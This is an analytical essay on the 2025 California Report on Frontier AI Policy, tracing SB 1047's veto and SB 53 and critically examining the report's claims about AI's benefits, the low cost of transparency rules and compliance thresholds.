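# Innovation and economic benefit in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy

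## Why the report was written and what it recommends

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recommends how California should govern the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024. A group of scholars, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published it on 17 June 2025, and three months later Newsom signed a law that drew on it. Many of the companies that build these models are based in California, so the working group had to consider the industry's health as well as its dangers.

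### SB 1047 and the veto

The request grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, with a lower threshold for new models made by training one of these further. Its text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI legislation, imposed duties at each stage of a model's life. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish it with redactions. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks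 on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

The enforcement provisions were also heavy. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued for violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model above the $100 million threshold, the maximum first penalty would have exceeded $10 million. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models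 would have approved the regulations.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger. A law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system and would have held a large model to strict standards even for "the most basic functions", whether or not anyone had deployed it in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or fed it sensitive data. He wanted any such law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and where their abilities are heading.

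Little of Newsom's letter is about innovation. Near the start, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and he ended by asking for protection that would not needlessly thwart the technology's promise. He did not estimate what the bill would cost or give an example of work it would stop.

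The Governor agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener replied that the Governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener had a point, because extending the rules to small but dangerous models would have covered more developers and hindered innovation more.

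### The co-leads and their task

On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that three people would help the state find a different approach. Jennifer Tour Chayes was dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

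Newsom asked them for "workable guardrails" for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio and video, and for a science-based trajectory analysis of the most capable models and their risks. The wording is close to that of his veto message, and the three were to supply the evidence he had found missing from SB 1047. That December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a progress note, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), which described the aim as practical guardrails "while fostering the innovation ecosystem". Concern for the industry was therefore part of the assignment from the beginning, rather than a conclusion the working group reached by weighing evidence.

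One of the three had already taken a public position on the bill. Less than two months before the veto, Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, a commentary for the magazine Fortune, argued that SB 1047 would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies most. Her reasoning had several strands:

- Developers would be liable when other people misused their models. Since nobody can foresee every use, they would "pull back and act defensively".
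- Programmers would hesitate to build on openly shared models if a compulsory "kill switch" might one day disable them.
- Students and academic researchers, who depend on open models, would lose access to what they study.
- The computing and cost threshold was arbitrary, and the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

The shutdown duty in the text in the AGORA archive applies only to models and copies that the developer controls, which weakens the kill-switch objection. Li called legislation critical to the safe advancement of AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

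Li also had a commercial interest in the field because she ran an AI startup. Cuéllar's ties to the industry came later. In January 2026 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). The trust is an independent body meant to keep the company to its public-benefit mission. In July he left Carnegie and gave up his trust seat to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer, responsible for policy and government relations worldwide, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026). He had made the move by November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie study with Singer as lead writer and Cuéllar among the co-authors, which lists him as "now at Anthropic". The first appointment came seven months after the final report, so it is not evidence of a conflict of interest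 at the time of writing, but it is relevant to how close the co-leads are to the companies they wrote about.

### From draft to final version

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers of the final report, which has 23 authors, all writing in their own names and not for their institutions. The working group released a draft on 18 March 2025. Two dozen experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The working group also received more than 60 submissions through an online feedback form, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. It summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so readers cannot trace a change to a particular company or campaign.

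Some changes in the final report strengthen the case for rules, while others respond to worries about their burden. Bommasani and colleagues added several paragraphs of new evidence on risk, including developers' own findings that their models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. They also wrote more about aligning California's requirements with those of other jurisdictions, so that companies need not comply twice, and acknowledged that the First Amendment limits what a state can force a company to disclose. They sharpened their criticism of thresholds based only on training compute, which had been one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047.

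### Terms, principles and exclusions

In the report, a foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, costly to build, that can power many different applications. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. In March 2025 the working group's examples included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, but newer models have since replaced all three. Transparency means that developers disclose, chiefly to the public, how they build, test and secure their models and how people use them. The working group favoured public disclosure over private reports to regulators in many cases, arguing that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

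The report's overall approach is "trust but verify." Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so policy should rely on their expertise, but outsiders must be able to check their claims. The main tool for checking is third-party evaluation, in which people with no commercial tie to a developer test its model. The working group considers disclosure alone insufficient because developers can only disclose what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of their own technology.

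The report recommends eight principles. Policy should balance AI's benefits against its material risks. It should draw on a broad range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison, without waiting for harm to occur. Lawmakers should make early choices carefully because these are hard to undo. They should set incentives that protect consumers, use industry's expertise and recognise developers with leading safety practices. Companies now disclose little, and more transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust. The report proposes to increase it through whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and the publication of information. Evaluators should have legal safe harbours, since they can now face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service. The state should also have an adverse event reporting system, which collects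 reports of harm or malfunction once a product is in use. Finally, the thresholds that decide who must comply, such as an amount of computing power or revenue, should follow from the purpose of the policy, and officials should be able to revise or replace them as the technology changes.

The working group offered its principles as material for lawmakers to use, and argued neither for nor against any particular legislation. It left out AI's effects on labour and the future of work, the environmental effects of large data centres, and many specific ways people could misuse AI. It said it chose this scope because it read Newsom's request as centred on frontier models. The omission of labour is awkward for a report that sets out to balance benefits and risks. The second sentence of the executive summary lists economic productivity among AI's promised benefits, but the report does not analyse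 the jobs that this productivity might displace.

### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations and as "much narrower than its predecessor", partly because lawmakers had cut it back to meet objections. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same computing figure, so Newsom accepted a test he had criticised a year earlier. These developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier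 model, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. "Large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek up to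 $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law drops SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its compulsory audits. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but need not hire any. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether the definitions of who is covered need updating.

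## What the report says about AI's benefits and California's position

Bommasani and colleagues are optimistic about AI's benefits but give few details. In the executive summary, they write that continued progress could bring "profound advances" in scientific discovery, economic productivity and social well-being. They list seven fields in which breakthroughs from California could be transformative: agriculture, biotechnology, clean technology, education, finance, medicine and public health, and transportation. The introduction repeats the list word for word, and neither passage describes a specific application in any of them. The introduction's only source for AI's "tremendous benefits" is *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, a 2024 paper by nine researchers, including Cuéllar himself and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

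The working group thought good policy could increase AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks. It said California could attract skilled people, help workers learn new skills, start projects that bring different sectors together, and keep conditions favourable for startups. The report gives these ideas only a paragraph, while it covers in detail how policy can limit harm. Hardly any of them appear in the report's eight principles, although the section on thresholds does suggest exempting small businesses where the aim is to encourage startups. Some commenters on the draft asked for workforce training or public funding for AI research, but the working group listed both among "out-of-scope topics".

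### Benefits without numbers

The working group did not estimate what AI is worth to California, though it did use economic figures on other subjects. In a passage on pesticide rules, it notes that the state's farms took in $59.4 billion in 2023. It also cites the Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate change for the British government, which estimated that inaction would cost 5 per cent of GDP a year, and possibly as much as 20 per cent, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues call this comparison a useful lesson for AI policy but do not attempt a similar calculation.

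The working group may have been right not to estimate the size of AI's benefits. It notes that experts disagree about whether AI's abilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, so a precise figure could have been misleading. But without even a rough range, "balancing" benefits and risks can only mean bearing both in mind, which cannot settle whether the harm a rule prevents would justify delaying a useful medical product by six months. The working group's claim that disclosure costs developers little is therefore important, because a rule that costs almost nothing can be judged without knowing how large the benefits are.

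Leaving out jobs makes the weighing even harder. The same change can raise productivity and eliminate jobs, as when a company finds that it can do its work with half the staff. The net benefit could be smaller than the working group suggests if displaced workers struggle to find new jobs, or larger if AI creates more work than it removes. The working group does ask for more information on how people use AI models, partly so that researchers can project the effects on employment. Companies disclose little about this. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academic researchers, major developers averaged 15 per cent for transparency about the downstream impact of their models.

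### Weighing uncertain risks

The risks are hard to measure too. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from Bengio's international report. If governments act early, on limited evidence, their rules may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave them unprepared for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, or too late to prevent the damage. The dilemma is mild for harms that have already occurred, such as scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. It is much more serious for AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI systems, where the evidence is growing but unclear. Some experts think society-wide harm is decades away, while others think it could come within months.

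The working group's solution is to favour policies that produce evidence: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and reports of harm. This approach makes sense for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. It is less helpful to a lawmaker deciding whether to block the release of a dangerous model, who may have to act before the evidence arrives.

The working group also recommends that policymakers centre their decisions on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous virus, but a search engine would have found the same instructions just as easily, the marginal risk is small. The idea is useful because it stops people from blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it.

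However, the working group applies this test only to harms. A matching test for benefits would measure how much AI adds to what doctors or farmers can do with their existing tools, and how much of that gain a particular rule would prevent. Subtracting the baseline from the risks but not from the benefits makes AI look better than it should. The baseline can also move as people get used to each generation of models, so the next may seem to add little risk even as the total risk keeps rising. Some of the final report's own evidence suggests that the added risk is already more than trivial. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of virology skills, and help from a model with those skills is different in kind from a list of search results.

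### The 2023 survey

Bommasani and colleagues cite a poll by Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues (2023), the *2023 Carnegie California Global Affairs Survey*, as evidence that the public is uncertain. YouGov surveyed 1,500 Californian adults in July and August 2023. When asked how they felt about generative AI, 31 per cent said they were worried and 17 per cent pessimistic, while 27 per cent were optimistic and 11 per cent excited. The working group concluded that opinion was divided, with "slightly more" people negative than positive. It added that carefully designed policies could ease the fears of the most worried and help to realise the benefits.

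That reading is generous, because negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 48 per cent to 38, a wider gap than sampling error would explain. The working group also saw "widespread enthusiasm" about AI's effect on science and health care, but only 30 per cent of respondents were excited or optimistic about science and 27 per cent about health care. A similar share, 28 per cent, were worried or pessimistic about jobs and the economy. This was the most common worry in the survey, but the working group chose not to cover the subject.

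The working group also left out the survey result most relevant to its task. About four in ten respondents said that governments at each level were "not doing enough" about AI's potential benefits and risks, and fewer than one in ten said "too much". Klaus and colleagues did not ask whether particular rules would reassure anyone, so the working group's hope that good policy will calm the public does not come from the survey. The working group knew the survey well, because Cuéllar's institution published it and Klaus helped write both it and the report.

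Later polling is gloomier, though the questions differ and an advocacy group commissioned it. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 Californian adults conducted between April and July 2025, too late for the working group to use. It found that 55 per cent were more concerned than excited about future advances. The MacArthur Foundation, which funded the study, adds in its summary, *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*, that 59 per cent feared AI would benefit only wealthy corporations and 70 per cent wanted strong laws to make it fair. These respondents were worried about who gets the benefits, which a statewide total would not show even if the working group had produced one.

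### California as host

The working group argues that California has "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI safe because so much of the industry and its research is based there, and that society will enjoy AI's benefits only if the state does so. This assumes that having the companies nearby gives the state real power over them, and that whoever can prevent a harm at its source should do so. It also treats safety as something the benefits depend on rather than as a competing goal.

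The word "capability" is the weak point. Of the eight frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues name as examples, three come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. Californian companies could also leave the state, taking jobs and tax revenue with them, though this might not free them from a law like SB 53, which defines developers by the models they train rather than where they are based. The working group does not estimate how likely companies are to move. Some commenters on the draft doubted that California had the technical expertise to oversee the industry.

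The working group replies that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised risk evaluations. This is practical, but it makes the state's capability depend partly on the federal government. The argument from responsibility is stronger, because a state has a duty to protect its residents whether or not it hosts the AI companies. The working group also wants state rules to leave room for federal ones that offer comparable protection.

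### California as a model

The working group also hopes that other governments will copy California. The draft said the state's governance could "set a trailblazing example with worldwide impact", a line the news site CalMatters quoted on the day of the draft's release. The final report adds that California could provide a "blueprint" for policies beyond its borders. There is some precedent in the "California Effect" that Klaus and colleagues describe, in which the state's rules on car emissions and on pork and poultry farming have changed practice elsewhere in the country. There was also plenty of demand for a model, since state legislators across the United States introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone.

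But if every state tries to lead, companies may face dozens of different sets of rules, and bad rules can spread as easily as good ones. Other places may also not welcome California's influence. In the 2023 survey, 48 per cent of Californians were at least somewhat comfortable with their laws shaping practice in other parts of the United States, and 40 per cent were comfortable with this happening abroad. Among Republicans, 57 per cent were uncomfortable with influencing the rest of the country. GovTech's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* reports that Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation when the final report came out. If the moratorium had passed, California would have had little left to offer as a model.

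Bommasani and colleagues respond to the worry about conflicting rules by repeatedly calling for alignment. They say states can try new policies "while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions", and that any new disclosure rule should take account of existing ones so that companies do not report the same thing twice. This is sensible, but it is in tension with the wish to lead, since leading means acting before there are rules to align with or departing from those that exist. The working group does not say which standard should prevail when two conflict. SB 53 set its threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Although the two thresholds are not harmonised, the higher one adds no burden for the developers it exempts from California's rules.

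It is not yet clear whether the blueprint is working. In November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote that how California carried out SB 53 would affect AI governance across the United States and worldwide. Three of the twelve had worked on the California report, so this is partly the report's own writers restating their case.

### American competitiveness

A third reason for state action is to protect the country's reputation. Semiconductors, cloud computing and consumer internet services from California have strengthened the American economy, and the working group attributes American competitiveness to high standards of quality and safety as well as to innovation. It warns that failures could "fundamentally undermine the credibility of U.S. AI offerings" just as other countries are choosing which AI systems to adopt, which implies that safety rules can protect exports.

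Most of this was new in the final report. People who commented on the draft raised national competitiveness and wider geopolitics, and several urged California to avoid overregulation and encourage companies to compete on safety. In response, the working group added a discussion of how high standards could strengthen the country's position, which treats competitiveness as a reason to regulate well, though critics often cite it as a reason not to regulate.

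The evidence is thin, though. The passage cites two works of policy analysis, one co-written by Singer, and no data on how foreign customers choose between AI systems. Customers may care more about price and performance, in which case a rule that slowed American developers would help their Chinese rivals. The working group's own history of the internet also weakens the argument. It describes how engineers built the early network with serious security flaws that still cause heavy losses, but American internet companies came to lead the world anyway. Safety failures do not always drive customers away, especially when the product is useful and the alternatives are no safer.

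The working group responds by asking for "carefully targeted" rules that match those elsewhere and by supporting domestic adoption of AI, which it expects to raise productivity. This approach limits the possible damage from regulation but does not show that regulation would win American companies more business.

### The Governor's version

The California Governor's Office was blunter about the state's economic interest. Its release announcing the draft, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), included a statement from Newsom that the industry should advance in a way that "maintains our economic dominance" as well as benefiting the public. Its release on the final version, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), presented the report mainly as a defence of public safety against the proposed moratorium. Both releases describe California as continuing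 to "dominate" the sector.

The working group also flatters California, calling it "the epicenter of global AI innovation". But it writes about the competitiveness of the United States, which is a different goal from keeping the industry in California. If a company moved from San Francisco to Texas, the state would lose a great deal and the country little. The risk of such moves therefore gives a Governor who wants California to dominate a reason to avoid burdensome rules, and the working group's argument about national competitiveness does not supply that reason.

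The Governor's Office also gave more concrete examples of benefits, including state projects that use generative AI to reduce highway congestion, improve road safety and help staff at a call centre, and a 2024 agreement with the chipmaker NVIDIA to bring AI courses and laboratories to community colleges. These examples are modest compared with the working group's list of seven fields, but their results could be measured.

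Its main economic statistic is less useful. Both releases repeat that California has "32 of the 50 top AI companies worldwide", the figure in Newsom's veto message of September 2024. Neither gives a source or explains what makes a company "top", and the number did not change in nine months. A count of companies also doesn't show how much they invest, how many people they employ or how much tax they pay.

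The gains appear uneven within the state. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) study of its 2025 survey of Californians described a Bay Area economy "re-energized" by interest in AI, but said generative AI had created difficulties for the entertainment industry in Los Angeles. Bay Area residents were also less likely than other Californians to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The study appeared in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show how companies responded to the law.

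The state government also has a direct stake in the AI boom. In *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, the columnist Walters (2026) observed that California's politicians are trying to get tougher on AI while relying on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the state budget. That gives them a reason to protect the industry's profits even where stricter rules would serve residents better.

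## The argument that transparency need not slow innovation

The working group did not estimate the value of AI's benefits, so it could not show that a burdensome rule would be worthwhile. It argued instead that the rules it favoured would impose very little burden. Opponents of disclosure rules say such rules endanger privacy, security, trade secrets and free expression, and also innovation, because reporting duties "may delay progress". Bommasani and colleagues accept that many fields face real trade-offs of this kind. They think AI is different for now, because its disclosure practices are so undeveloped that companies could reveal much more "at minimal, if any, cost" to their other priorities.

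### The Pareto frontier

The argument uses the economic concept of a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can raise one value without lowering another. A change that raises one value and lowers none is a Pareto improvement, which is possible only before reaching the frontier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders have 100 questions about an AI company's models. The company answers 30 of them and releases ten products a year. Its staff have already written up answers to another 20, so it can publish those and still release ten products, which is a Pareto improvement. Answering 30 more would require new tests, which would take engineers away from product work and cut releases to eight a year. The company therefore reaches the Pareto frontier at 50 answers, beyond which more transparency means fewer products.

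Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" that AI companies can still become more transparent without sacrificing other goals, because the technology and its norms are immature. On innovation, they add that companies already produce much of the information they would disclose for their own use, that government can make reporting cheaper, and that verified disclosure will reduce lawsuits and start a "race to the top" in safety.

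Even if all of this is true, it shows only that some extra disclosure would not slow innovation. In the example, a law requiring 45 answers would not reduce the company's output, but one requiring 80 would mean two fewer products a year. The working group does not estimate how much disclosure a law could require before it slowed innovation.

### What low scores show

The evidence for immature norms comes mainly from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani helped to create. Besides the 15 per cent for downstream impact, developers averaged only 34 per cent for training data and 31 per cent for risk mitigation in the 2024 edition. These scores show that companies disclose little, but not that they could disclose more without slowing innovation. A company would get the same score whether it kept quiet about its training data out of carelessness or because the data is its main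 advantage over rivals. A careless company could disclose more without slowing its innovation, but one protecting its advantage might not be able to.

The history of the Index is more helpful, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
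|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six |

In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. No law required them to do so and they had only a few months, so the burden cannot have been great. This is good evidence for the working group's view. But the companies chose what to reveal and presumably began with whatever was easiest to disclose. Some of the new information was just a statement that a company had not used human labour to create its training data.

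One possible reason companies don't disclose more, even if disclosure is inexpensive, is that a company that publishes alone helps its rivals. This favours regulation. If all companies must publish, each also learns from the others, so a legal duty may harm a company less than the same disclosure made voluntarily. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy mentions competitive pressures that discourage transparency, but it does not develop this point.

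The drop in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers and stay in business. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, but none of them built any of the models that the working group named as frontier examples. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did, and they were in a group that averaged 36. xAI scored 14. The most transparent companies also sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on more information. The Index does not measure research output or the speed of product releases, so it cannot show whether transparent companies innovate less.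 Wan and colleagues, who include Bommasani, list "what are the costs of transparency?" among the questions they hope their work will help answer. Six months earlier, the California report had described those costs as minimal, if any.

### From internal documents to public ones

Companies test their models and assess risks for their own purposes, and the working group is right that sharing this work costs less than creating it from scratch. But before a company publishes a document written for colleagues, lawyers usually have to check whether it reveals trade secrets or makes a promise the company may not keep, and security staff have to remove details that would help attackers. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that the reports SB 53 requires could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance burdens. If reviewing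 these documents holds up a model's release, the delay may cost the company far more than the legal work.

The working group responds to most of these concerns. Rules can limit public disclosure to what competitors already know, and companies can give more sensitive facts to the government, provided that it keeps them secure. Companies can also describe risks in general terms, and warn affected firms about a specific vulnerability before making it public. Very little of the information concerns private individuals. These limits are sensible, but they make disclosure less useful as well as less risky. If companies publish only what their rivals know, experts may learn little, and the public will hear least about the subjects on which companies are most secretive.

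Companies also lack some of the information the working group wants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know how people use their models, especially open ones, which anyone can download. They suggest collecting figures from the services that host models instead. That may be a good idea, but downstream impact was the lowest-scoring topic in 2024, and raising its score would take new work by other companies.

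### Keeping reporting cheap

The working group says government can make reporting less burdensome by building a good interface, avoiding duplicate requests and asking for information it can act on. That depends on how well officials do their job, and SB 53 is an early test. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* objects to the requirement that large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments even when nothing has changed. It argues that the summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analyse and share them usefully. A few extra documents a year will not slow a company with revenue above $500 million, but requiring them is a poor start for a system meant to collect only useful information.

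Duplicated compliance work may be less of a problem for frontier developers than for companies that sell AI for particular uses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with international approaches, although it calls the consensus imperfect. A frontier developer should therefore be able to reuse much of its work. By contrast, according to Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a hiring tool must satisfy California's record-keeping and bias-testing rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent audits, and each jurisdiction defines the key terms differently.

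Making reports easy to send can also move the cost to the state, which has to read them. The working group notes that a federal agency's system for reviewing cyber incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years, but thinks the benefits probably far exceed this. It also thinks companies would bear little of the cost of a similar system for AI, because they would report only when something went wrong.

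### Lawsuits and the "race to the top"

The working group also claims that disclosure will save companies money. It argues that a company that publishes its safety practices and lets outsiders check them can show in court that it followed best practice, which protects it. Lawsuits would then fall mainly on careless companies, and developers would compete to be safer because everyone could see which companies were careless. The working group first writes that verified disclosure could "potentially" reduce liability, but a few pages later it writes that lower litigation exposure "will reduce" developers' costs. It cites no data on lawsuits for either statement.

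Disclosure can also help people who sue AI companies. Suppose a company publishes a finding that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, releases it anyway, and the advice injures someone. The injured person's lawyer already has evidence that the company knew. A published safety promise also helps anyone who can show that the company broke it. This legal risk may be good for the public, since it gives companies a reason to fix the problems they find, but it doesn't save them money. It also gives them a reason to look less hard for problems or to describe them vaguely.

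The report does not recommend any legal protection for developers that disclose. Its proposed safe harbours cover outside researchers, and a footnote distinguishes these from protections for developers. SB 813, a California law that creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, may help a little. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues. The criteria for approving auditors are not due until May 2027, so it is too early to know whether the law will reduce anyone's legal bills.

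A race to the top also requires someone to verify what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Index gives some idea of what public comparison achieves by itself. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom but have little incentive to reach the top. Three rounds of public scoring have not started a race among the largest developers, though customers might respond more strongly to a ranking of safety than to one of disclosure.

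The working group concedes that transparency alone is insufficient, and discusses the fear of "transparency washing", in which companies publish a great deal and change nothing. Its "trust but verify" approach also calls for outside verification, which weakens the claim that transparency imposes little burden. The reasons for that claim apply to documents a company already has, whereas independent testing requires access, help from the company's staff and perhaps time before a release. People who commented on the draft also pointed out that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards. The working group has made a reasonable case that disclosure would burden companies little, but has not made one for verification.

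### Seat belts, stairs and cigarettes

Bommasani and colleagues use history to argue that safety rules and innovation can coexist. Despite opposition from the car industry, the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt. By a federal estimate, seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. The working group adds that seat belts did not make American carmakers less competitive or cars unaffordable. California's building code regulates details as small as the height of a stair, yet "homes get built every day". Pesticide regulators test products for toxicity but allow emergency exemptions to protect harvests, and California combines fines with support for safer methods of pest control.

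The survival of these industries under regulation is weak evidence that regulation did not slow them. Builders still put up homes, but that does not show how many more they would have built, or how much more cheaply, under a looser code. The working group cites no source for its claim about carmakers. The rules in these examples mostly govern products rather than what companies publish, so they reveal little about how burdensome disclosure is. The pesticide example is the most useful because it shows how exemptions can protect an industry's output while keeping the rule in place.

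Tobacco is a better comparison because it concerns information. Cigarette companies spent decades casting doubt on the harms of smoking, which their own research had confirmed. In 1998, four of them reached a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general that required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The working group concludes that secrecy leads to expensive lawsuits. But the settlement came more than four decades after strong evidence emerged, and the companies sold a lot of cigarettes in between. Although secrecy was a disaster for smokers, honesty might have cost the companies more.

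The tobacco case also includes a disclosure rule that companies could easily meet. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for this line in place of a stronger warning, and the working group believes that the weaker wording prevented larger changes in smoking habits. An industry may find a disclosure rule easy to meet because the rule changes little.

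The working group acknowledges limits to its comparisons. Governments can regulate buildings and pesticides within a territory much more easily than software. Wearing a seat belt reduces a driver's own risk, but individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. The working group also says it does not mean to equate AI companies' motives with those of tobacco companies. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies are more cooperative, since they already publish safety frameworks and test results. Others complained that the cases were mostly policy successes and suggested additional ones. The working group recorded these criticisms but said it disagreed with many of those it received.

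One missing case is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The high price of regulating AI* says multiple studies associate the law with fewer new apps and a more concentrated market. The GDPR governs how organisations of all sizes handle personal data, so its effects do not predict those of a disclosure law aimed at a few AI developers. But including it would have been a useful warning that regulation can favour large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

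### Who should have to comply

The working group knew of this danger and wants policy to avoid burdens that "unfairly support incumbent players". It favors proportionality, which means matching a company's duties to the risk it poses without exceeding what the company can manage. Laws usually do this through thresholds, but the working group distrusts the simplest ones.

Company size is a bad guide to danger because small companies can build powerful models, as DeepSeek did. A test based on headcount might miss Anthropic or OpenAI but catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Training compute is also a flawed measure, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and models now do more of their computing while people are using them. The working group would accept compute as an easy first filter but not as the only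 test. The legal research group LawAI, in its comments on the draft, was more enthusiastic, calling compute an "excellent initial filter", although it too wanted lawmakers to combine it with exemptions and different tiers of duties.

For safety rules, Bommasani and colleagues see more promise in thresholds based on a model's test results or its actual impact. These follow risk more closely but make planning harder. A developer can estimate compute before training, but learns how dangerous the model is only after training, and how many people use it only after release. A company that cannot tell whether a law will apply to it may hold back, so the best threshold for safety may not be the best for innovation.

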